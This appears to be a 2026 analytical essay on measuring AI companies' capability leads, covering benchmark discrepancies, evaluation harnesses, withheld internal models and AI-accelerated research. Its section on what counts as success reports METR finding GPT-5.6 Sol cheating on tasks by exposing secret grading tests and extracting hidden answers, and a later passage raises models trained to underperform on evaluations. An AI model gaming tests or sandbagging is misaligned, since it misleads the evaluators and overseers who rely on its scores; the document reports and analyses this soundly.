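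A week after Kimi K3's launch, AISI and CAISI published a joint study of its hacking abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities.

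These results are consistent, because a model can build attractive websites and still be poor at attacking software. Only the Arena result would suggest that the American companies had no lead left, and it covers a narrow skill.

### The late-November estimate of nine months

The longest recent estimate of the lag for Chinese models in general is "up to nine months", which Tom's Hardware published in late November. This is a forecast of how far the gap could grow if Chinese developers find it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The article starts from an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, but it gives no source for the nine months.

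The evidence in the article suggests that the gap has widened. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to chips. On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 was only three points from the top in July. In September the gap was at most 11 points, since the two best Chinese models scored higher than GLM-5.3 Flash, which had 42. In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, 18 fewer than Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis revised the index between these readings, so it is unclear how much of the increase from three points to 18 is real.

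### The estimates side by side

| Date | Who trails whom | Measured on | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to June 2026 | Each new record holder behind the last | ECI | About 7 weeks (median) | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | Anthropic behind OpenAI | ECI | 1.7 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| September 2026 | Meta behind Anthropic | Intelligence Index | At most about 3 months | Calculated from Artificial Analysis |
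| Average since 2023 | Chinese models behind American ones | ECI | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | Best Chinese model behind Anthropic's | Model performance | 2.7 percent | Stanford, in Business Today |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | DeepSeek's own assessment | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek, in aicentral |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | Tests in five fields | About 8 months | NIST |
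| April 2026 | Open models behind closed ones | Cyber only | 5.7 months | Lyptus, in The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models behind the frontier | General capability | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Chinese models before GLM-5.2 behind American ones | Public tests | 4 to 6 months | Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times |
| June 2026 | The same | Private tests | 8 to 10 months | The same |
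| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 behind Western models | Intelligence Index | About 4 months | Hindustan Times |
| July 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months | AISI, in The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 behind American models | ECI | 4.4 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models behind the frontier | General capability | 3 to 6 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
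| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 behind closed models | Cyber only | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Late November 2026 | Chinese models behind Western ones | Forecast, if restrictions bite | Up to 9 months | Tom's Hardware |

The largest difference in the table comes from which rival the lead is measured against. The estimated lead is seven weeks for an American company slowing down alone and seven months for American companies slowing down together.

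The best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, so on the same test and date, China's lag can't be longer than the lag of open-weight models. Epoch AI's figures of seven months for Chinese models and four for open-weight ones don't contradict this, because the seven months is an average over several years and the four months describes May 2026. China's lag may be shorter than the open-weight figures suggest, because, according to Anthropic's policy paper, Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

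Estimates also depend on when in the year they are made. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new model, then grows by a day every day until its next advance. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on 16 July. If no Chinese developer had improved on it by early September, the Chinese lag would have grown to six months, even with no new American release. Many estimates in the table were made just after a major Chinese release, so they tend to be low.

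Estimates of how far the same model lags differ because testers choose different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was three to six months behind according to its developer, five months behind on AISI's separate cyber tasks and eight months behind according to CAISI. In June, GLM-5.2's lag ranged from about four months on the Intelligence Index to a year on SimpleBench.

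## Why do benchmarks give different leads for the same companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 within two days of each other in September 2026, so release dates can't explain why some tests put OpenAI ahead and others Anthropic. The results differ because of the tests themselves and how people run, score and combine them.

### Different skills

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for Astra and Fable 5.1 on 15 capability tests, and Astra leads on 14. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model does technical jobs by typing commands into a computer terminal, Astra scored 57.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. Fable 5.1 leads only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where it scored 65.0 percent and Astra scored 57.2. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI gives no score for Fable 5.1 but shows Astra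 far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI's model appears to have a clear lead on the tests OpenAI chose, winning 14 of 15. In the same announcement, Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 points to 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, whose tests Artificial Analysis chose.

An average of several tests depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose an index consisted only of Humanity's Last Exam, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 leads by 7.8 points, and Terminal-Bench, where OpenAI's Astra leads by 2.1. Fable 5.1 would come first if the exam made up more than about 21 percent of the index, and Astra would come first if it made up less. No weighting is correct for every purpose. A company worried about models that operate computers, for example, would give Terminal-Bench most of the weight.

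In the autumn, two combined scores ranked OpenAI and Google in opposite orders. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 55 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. In November, the Chinese ranking SuperCLUE put Argon first with 73.62 points and Sol second with 71.76, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). One of SuperCLUE's five parts tests models on very long texts, and Argon scored 95.63 on it. Artificial Analysis had just dropped its own long-text test from its index, which probably explains some of the difference.

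Rankings by users' votes reflect preferences and do not measure ability, as IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) cautions. It reports that in the last week of November Google held the top three places in Arena's general ranking and OpenAI had no model in the top ten, while Anthropic held the top three places for front-end coding. In the general ranking Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had 1,503 points, one more than the company's November model, Fable 5.2. Taken at face value, these scores mean that Anthropic made no progress in nine months. Scores in this ranking hardly rise from one model to the next, so an analyst can't turn a gap into months.

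### The software around the model

Most modern tests require a harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The harness gives the model a description of each new situation, carries out the model's chosen actions, and controls how much the model can remember of earlier steps. Memory matters a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that are all solvable by people but come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and remembering what happened.

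ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

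The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning the model did before acting, which users can set. Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7 percent on the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best Standard run.

News coverage often mixed scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter and the lower one from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness alone, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large jump.

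OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on this test depends just as heavily on the harness:

| Comparison on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the Standard harness | 62.7% | 30.2% | 32.5 points |
| Astra on the Provider Adapter, Opus 5 on the Standard harness | 99.9% | 30.2% | 69.7 points |
| Astra on the Provider Adapter, Opus 5 on a third company's harness | 99.9% | 99.95% | None |

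The last Opus 5 score comes from Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents and ran the test with its own product. That makes the score weaker evidence than ARC Prize's runs. If it is accurate, though, much of the 69.7-point gap came from a difference in harnesses, which a rival can remove by writing software, without training a better model.

ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. OpenAI objects that those conditions understate what its models can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra came out, describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. OpenAI's objection is reasonable when judging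 how capable or dangerous a model is in use, since customers can switch these features on. But a comparison between companies would then have to give every rival's model the best available harness too. Astra's 99.9 percent is therefore very weak evidence of how far OpenAI is ahead, even though it is strong evidence of what Astra can do.

Smaller differences in set-up also affect ordinary tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reported that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points, while Artificial Analysis found a lead of 7.1 points, 59.1 percent to 52.0. The test has only 66 tasks, each worth about a point and a half, so the gap OpenAI reported is one or two tasks.

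### Tests with no room at the top

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's set of mathematics problems, is nearly saturated. Astra scored 97.6 percent on it, so a far better model could beat Astra by at most 2.4 percentage points. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses for its index, an improvement that would raise a score of 50 percent to 71 would raise a score of 97.6 percent only to 99. A follower that reaches 98 percent next year will look level with OpenAI on this test, however much OpenAI's models have improved by then.

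GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, no longer shows large differences between models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 95.3 percent on it, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 93.7 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Gemini scored 19.1 percent and Fable scored 55.8 percent. Anyone who saw only the GPQA result would conclude that Google had caught up with Anthropic. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the best models had saturated it.

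METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable. This is because when a model still succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond anything it has tested. Two models with true horizons of 20 and 40 hours might therefore be impossible to tell apart. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that would hide a lead of more than four months.

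### What counts as a success

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on some of METR's tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

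The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model in February, more than four months before METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was therefore months behind Anthropic under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, but far ahead of everyone if cheating counts as success. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

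Each rule has a serious flaw. Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for a skill that the task was not designed to measure. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, which is why the confidence interval becomes so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different results even with the same rule. METR concludes from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, so the 270 hours is an implausible measure of OpenAI's lead.

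The choice of scoring method can even change which company looks like the nearest rival. On AutomationBench, the test of business workflows, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but no credit on a task where the model breaks one of the test's rules. By this measure Astra scored 68.5 percent, and the nearest competitors that Artificial Analysis names are xAI's Grok 4.6 with 66.7 percent and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with 62.2 percent. Artificial Analysis also reports how often each model completed a whole workflow. Astra did so 41.6 percent of the time, and the competitors it names are Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, with 32.1 and 28.3 percent.

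### Leaked and faulty questions

A model can do well on a test without having the skill behind it if its training data included the questions or answers. The cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench uses known software flaws, and information about old flaws circulates widely online. OpenAI tried to check for this problem by building a second version from flaws that had become known in the previous three months.

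Astra's score fell from 100 percent on the original test to 39.0 percent on the newer flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5 percent to 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole fall. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score also dropped relative to Astra's, from nearly four fifths of it to about a seventh. If exposure to old flaws is the reason, the original test made GPT-5.6 Sol look much closer to Astra than it was.

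Testers guard against leaks by keeping questions or answers secret. Private material made up about 20 percent of the Intelligence Index in the summer of 2026 and 60 percent from October. This change affects the measured American lead over China if Chinese developers train their models more heavily towards public tests than American developers do. Tveit Ihle found that earlier Chinese models lagged further behind on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that they do.

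The results from the Intelligence Index are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis reported with its October edition that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. More secrecy may have contributed, but the edition also included new tests, and the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, was new. AutomationBench points the other way, since GLM-5.3 came within about six points of Astra on the 657 private tasks that Artificial Analysis runs. American models may gain from familiar questions too, because OpenAI's own scores fell on recent software flaws.

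Some tests contain mistakes. Artificial Analysis found errors and ambiguities in the answer key of its long-text test. It also found that correct but slow programs were failing SciCode, a scientific programming test, so it raised the time limit from 60 seconds to 300. Such mistakes tend to shrink the gap between a strong model and a weak one. If a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, models that should score 90 and 60 percent will score about 81 and 54, and their gap will fall from 30 points to 27. A model that has memorised the key doesn't lose those points, so errors in the key can give it an advantage over models that haven't.

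### A changing index

In early September the Intelligence Index changed twice within a week, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI disappeared although neither company had changed its model.

| Edition | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's lead | Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 65.7 | 61.2 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 | 6 |

Artificial Analysis had replaced easier tests with harder ones, several of which suited Astra. One of the new tests, GDP.pdf, asks questions about long professional documents. Astra scored 33.2 percent on it and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2. Because the test made up a tenth of the index, this difference alone gave OpenAI a 0.7-point advantage. In October Artificial Analysis halved the test's weight, which halved that advantage.

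The last column of the table, which shows OpenAI's progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, matters as much as Anthropic's lead. The older edition shows almost no progress, while the newer one shows a great deal. Saturation may partly explain the difference, because easy questions can't show much improvement between two strong models.

Scores from different editions therefore can't be compared directly. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 points on edition 4.1.1. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 in late November on a later, harder edition, where it was the best model. The slightly lower score doesn't mean that Anthropic's models had got worse.

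The changes also make it hard to convert a gap on this index into months. Slope conversion needs a yearly gain measured on the same scale as the gap, but Artificial Analysis's version history lists nine editions between January and November 2026. In October the firm introduced a separate Progress Index, which, like Epoch's index, is meant to track models over time on one continuous scale.

### Does one combined score solve the problem?

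Averaging scores from several tests reduces random errors that affect one test at a time. If each of nine tests is off by about five points in either direction, independently of the others, their average will typically be off by less than two. But averaging doesn't remove errors that push every test the same way. If one company's models benefit from a certain type of harness, or were trained more heavily on public questions, they will gain on many tests at once.

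A combined score also makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is generally true. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every capability test for which OpenAI published both scores, in fields as different as mathematics, medicine and web browsing. OpenAI had reasons to leave out bad results, and Artificial Analysis (2026) did find one on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, where Astra was about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on a chess-style rating scale. But the pattern is strong enough for one number to predict a good deal about how a model will do on a new test. Epoch tries to capture that common factor with a single capability score.

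It is most useful for models that are far apart. When two companies are nearly level overall, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in September, the gaps between them on individual skills can be larger than the overall gap. A buyer who wants a good all-round model might ignore those gaps, but a company considering a slowdown often can't, because the reason for slowing may be one dangerous skill.

Astra's hacking abilities show how far such a skill can depart from the average. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, OpenAI's ECI score rose by about six points, roughly five months of progress at the normal rate. Its score rose by 0.3 points on the edition of the Intelligence Index in use when Astra came out. But the success rate on recent software flaws rose sevenfold, from 5.5 to 39.0 percent, an increase that neither combined score would have suggested. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level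 for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

The average can also understate a lead. In July, Kimi K3 was close behind the best American models on the Intelligence Index but far behind them at attacking software, so the American companies had considerably more room to slow down in that skill than the index implied.

A company could measure its lead on the dangerous skill alone, but it would then have only a handful of tests to average, so a quirk in any one of them could distort the result. Astra has already scored 100 percent on the original ExploitBench, so that test can't measure any further lead. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include an Anthropic score on the newer flaws. It does compare the companies on ExploitGym, another test of writing attacks, where Astra scored 42.4 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 30.4. Converting that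 12-point gap into months also requires knowing how fast ExploitGym scores normally rise, and the gains over previous models differ widely. OpenAI's score rose by 12 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, while Anthropic's rose by only two from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

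## What do public scores leave out?

Epoch AI's public comparison dates each model version by its release. It dates GPT-6 Astra to 3 September 2026, although OpenAI must have trained and tested it before then. A company planning a slowdown needs to know what its rivals have already built, including models they have trained and may be using internally but have not released.

Release dates still give the right lag if both companies hold their finished models back for equally long. If they don't, the lag in development differs from the lag in releases:

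development lag = release lag + (leader's holding time − follower's holding time).

Suppose companies A and B both release a model with 165 ECI points on 1 September. B has only just finished training its model, but A finished three months earlier, on 1 June. The companies look level by release date. If A kept improving at 14 points a year over the summer, it has an internal model with 168.5 points by 1 September and could stop for three months before B caught up. If A instead spent the summer testing that model and developed nothing stronger, it has already used up its lead, and the tie in public scores is accurate.

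### Models that stay inside the company

In April 2026 Anthropic's strongest model was missing from the public rankings. On 7 April, as University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts, Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had no intention of releasing to the public. It considered the model too good at hacking and gave it only to selected technology partners, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7, which became its best model on the ECI. Epoch had not published an official score for Mythos Preview when the writer Benjamin Todd looked for one in May, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

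OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In October 2026 it published mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The manuscripts show that the model existed by then, but not when OpenAI finished training it or what it would score on the ECI.

The most precise recent dates come from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and identified three unreleased models by code names. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR published its findings on 5 November, at least three months after Anthropic finished training Model 2.

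Companies have several reasons to keep a model to themselves. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have built Model 2 for internal work, or may have feared that releasing it would be dangerous or speed up competitors. Understanding AI points out that large models are also expensive to run, so a company that can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one.

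An internal model may be only slightly ahead of the public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. That is about three weeks of progress at the chart's rate for Anthropic of 29 points a year. But dprkay infers from the matching dates that each pair comes from a single pretrained model. If so, the gap comes from differences in later training and doesn't show how long Anthropic holds new models back.

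### Two more months for the American companies

ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead over China to allow for withheld models, which raises Epoch's average of seven months to nine. The two months are the author's personal estimate, based on the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

The adjustment is the difference between how long American and Chinese companies hold models back before release. If American companies wait two and a half months on average and Chinese companies wait two weeks, the true lead is two months longer than the gap between release dates. American companies sometimes wait longer than that, as they did with GPT-4 and Model 2. But these are conspicuous cases, and an average would also have to include models released soon after training.

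Government policy may lengthen the wait before American models are released. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) mention a US government programme that gives defenders 30 days' early access to new models so they can fix software flaws before attackers have the same tools. If the programme delays releases by the full 30 days, it accounts for half of ChinaTalk's adjustment. If Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic claims, the adjustment should be smaller.

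Adding the two months to one American company's lead over another would be a mistake, because OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold models, and accounting for those models could widen or narrow the gap between them.

### Computing power, staff, methods and data

Internal models show what a company has now. Its next models depend on its computing power, researchers, methods and data, and outsiders can observe some of these much better than others.

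Computing power is the easiest to estimate, at least for whole countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. Individual companies' computing power is harder to estimate because, although data centres are difficult to hide, several AI developers may rent chips in the same one.

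Even if we knew exactly how many chips a company has, we would not know how many it uses for research. A company with 100,000 chips that uses 30 percent of them for research has 30,000 research chips. A rival with 60,000 chips that uses 60 percent for research has 36,000, so the smaller company may well improve faster.

Outsiders can barely see that division. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, such as 70 percent, to serve customers. Its preferred way to check this is through auditors with the access of a privileged employee, though it says harsh penalties and protected whistleblowers might be enough. Serving customers is also hard to separate from doing research. A company could train its next model on records of customers' conversations, or pay an outside firm to generate training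 data on the firm's own chips.

Outsiders can roughly count a company's researchers from public profiles, but they can't tell which ones contribute most to its lead. Data that a company buys is less likely to give it a lasting lead. ChinaTalk notes that frontier companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and training environments, which sellers often offer to more buyers at much lower prices some months later.

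Research methods are the hardest input to observe, and they may matter most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. The evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, so an analyst who tracked only Anthropic's chips would have missed the change. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company withheld details of what is driving the speed-up because they are commercially valuable and could show others how to go faster.

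### When AI speeds up AI research

A company's best internal model is also one of its research tools. The leader gets the better tool first, so a small lead could grow.

Suppose A is two months ahead of B when a new internal model doubles A's research speed. If B continues at the old speed for six months, A makes twelve months of old-speed progress and B makes six, so A's lead grows from two months to eight, measured at the old speed. But if B gets an equally good research tool after two months, the gap stops growing at four months of old-speed progress. B can now cover that in two months, so A's lead in calendar time is the same as it was at the start.

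It therefore matters whether rivals can use the same tools. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that most of Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models under a computing deal, which would give Google much of the benefit of Anthropic's progress. Google can't benefit this way from a model that Anthropic keeps internal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with exclusive access to such a model has a strong incentive to guard it, which could widen the gap between internal and public models.

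Until the autumn of 2026, there was little evidence that AI had sped up overall AI progress much. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain was smaller because engineering is only part of the human work that goes into better algorithms. Better algorithms also require computing power for experiments, and the rest of AI progress comes from bigger training runs and more spending on data. Fist and colleagues reported that, as of August, Epoch AI's public benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. Epoch had linked the acceleration in 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

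METR's findings in November point to a much larger effect, at least inside Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models, and found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

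Unreleased models are an important part of the evidence. Adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With public models alone, he says, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. dprkay thinks there was both a jump and a smaller acceleration, and finds that a rate 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data after the jump quite well.

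There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Most importantly, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

The finding has consequences under Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic crosses it if overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

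None of this shows how far Anthropic is ahead of or behind OpenAI, because METR has not published a comparable study of OpenAI. In September Anthropic was about 1.7 months behind OpenAI on the ECI. If Anthropic moved at 1.9 times the old speed and OpenAI at the old speed, Anthropic would catch up in just under two months. If OpenAI had sped up by the same factor, Anthropic would not catch up.

The companies' own statements don't show how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August 2026, and OpenAI says that it has built an automated research intern. Anthropic's figure is a share of its work and OpenAI's claim is about what a system can do, so neither can be converted into a speed without more information. If Claude did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic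 would move 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude's work, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 percent. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them.

Employee surveys are no better as a common measure. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

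### Revenue and users

A company can trail its rivals in capability and still gain customers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's best public model was three points below the top score on the Intelligence Index. In May, Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. The best model may also have relatively few users. Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI score of any American model in mid-July, but thezvi describes its adoption as relatively low.

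A commercial lead can disappear before a capability lead does, because many customers don't need the best model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (its current subscription and usage income, projected over a year) at more than $65 billion in August. They think the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought in this money. A customer who only needs help with those tasks can switch to a cheaper Chinese model, even if American models are still months ahead.

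Companies also have a strong financial reason to guard their commercial lead. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. If that period lasts four months, a company that releases its model six weeks late loses about a third of it.

A pretraining delay reduces revenue only when the next model comes out late, since the company can keep selling its existing models until then. A company that worries most about this year's revenue might therefore accept a training delay more readily than a release delay, even though the training delay reduces its capability lead more.

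### Who can see more

Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal data can measure much of what public scores miss. METR saw Anthropic's scores for unreleased models and its data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide information in a few cases. METR also reviewed public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

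A lead depends on at least two companies, so an evaluator who works inside only one can't measure it. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei has proposed would have the same problem unless they could compare results across companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but the report assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies, not the companies' leads. Evaluators could also get misleading scores if a company trained a model to underperform on their tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

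Government testers with early access can evaluate a model 30 days before the public can. They still miss models that a company has no plans to release, and testing a finished model doesn't show how quickly the company is developing the next one.

A company's researchers know their own internal models best, but they know much less about their rivals'. They hear some news informally, and ChinaTalk mentions ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties. But they mostly have to compare their own internal models with their rivals' public ones, which makes their lead look longer than it is. If two companies are level and both hold their models back for two months, each will look two months ahead to its own researchers.

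## How quickly would rivals catch up if the leader slowed?

A six-month lead allows exactly six months of delay only if the follower keeps moving at the frontier's normal speed. Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, makes roughly this assumption. He says American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more. But Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. If those models stop improving, Chinese developers have less to learn from and may need a year to make the progress that American companies made in six months.

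*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, defines the "forward-looking gap" as the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. Most published figures, such as Epoch AI's average of seven months, instead measure how long after the leader a follower reached the same capability. The forward-looking gap is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future chips, staff and methods.

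### How much delay a lead can buy

Some simple arithmetic, which is illustrative and comes from no published source, shows how much depends on the follower's speed. Let *G* be the lead in months. Let *v* be the follower's speed and *p* the slowed leader's speed, both as fractions of the frontier's normal speed, with *p* smaller than *v*. The gap shrinks by *v* − *p* months every month, so

catch-up time = *G*/(*v* − *p*).

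Meanwhile the leader falls 1 − *p* months further behind its normal schedule every month, so by the time the follower draws level it has gained

delay = *G*(1 − *p*)/(*v* − *p*).

| Lead | Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Catch-up time | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Normal | Any speed *p* below normal | 2/(1 − *p*) months | 2 months |
| 6 months | Half | Halted | 12 months | 12 months |
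| 6 months | Half | Quarter | 24 months | 18 months |

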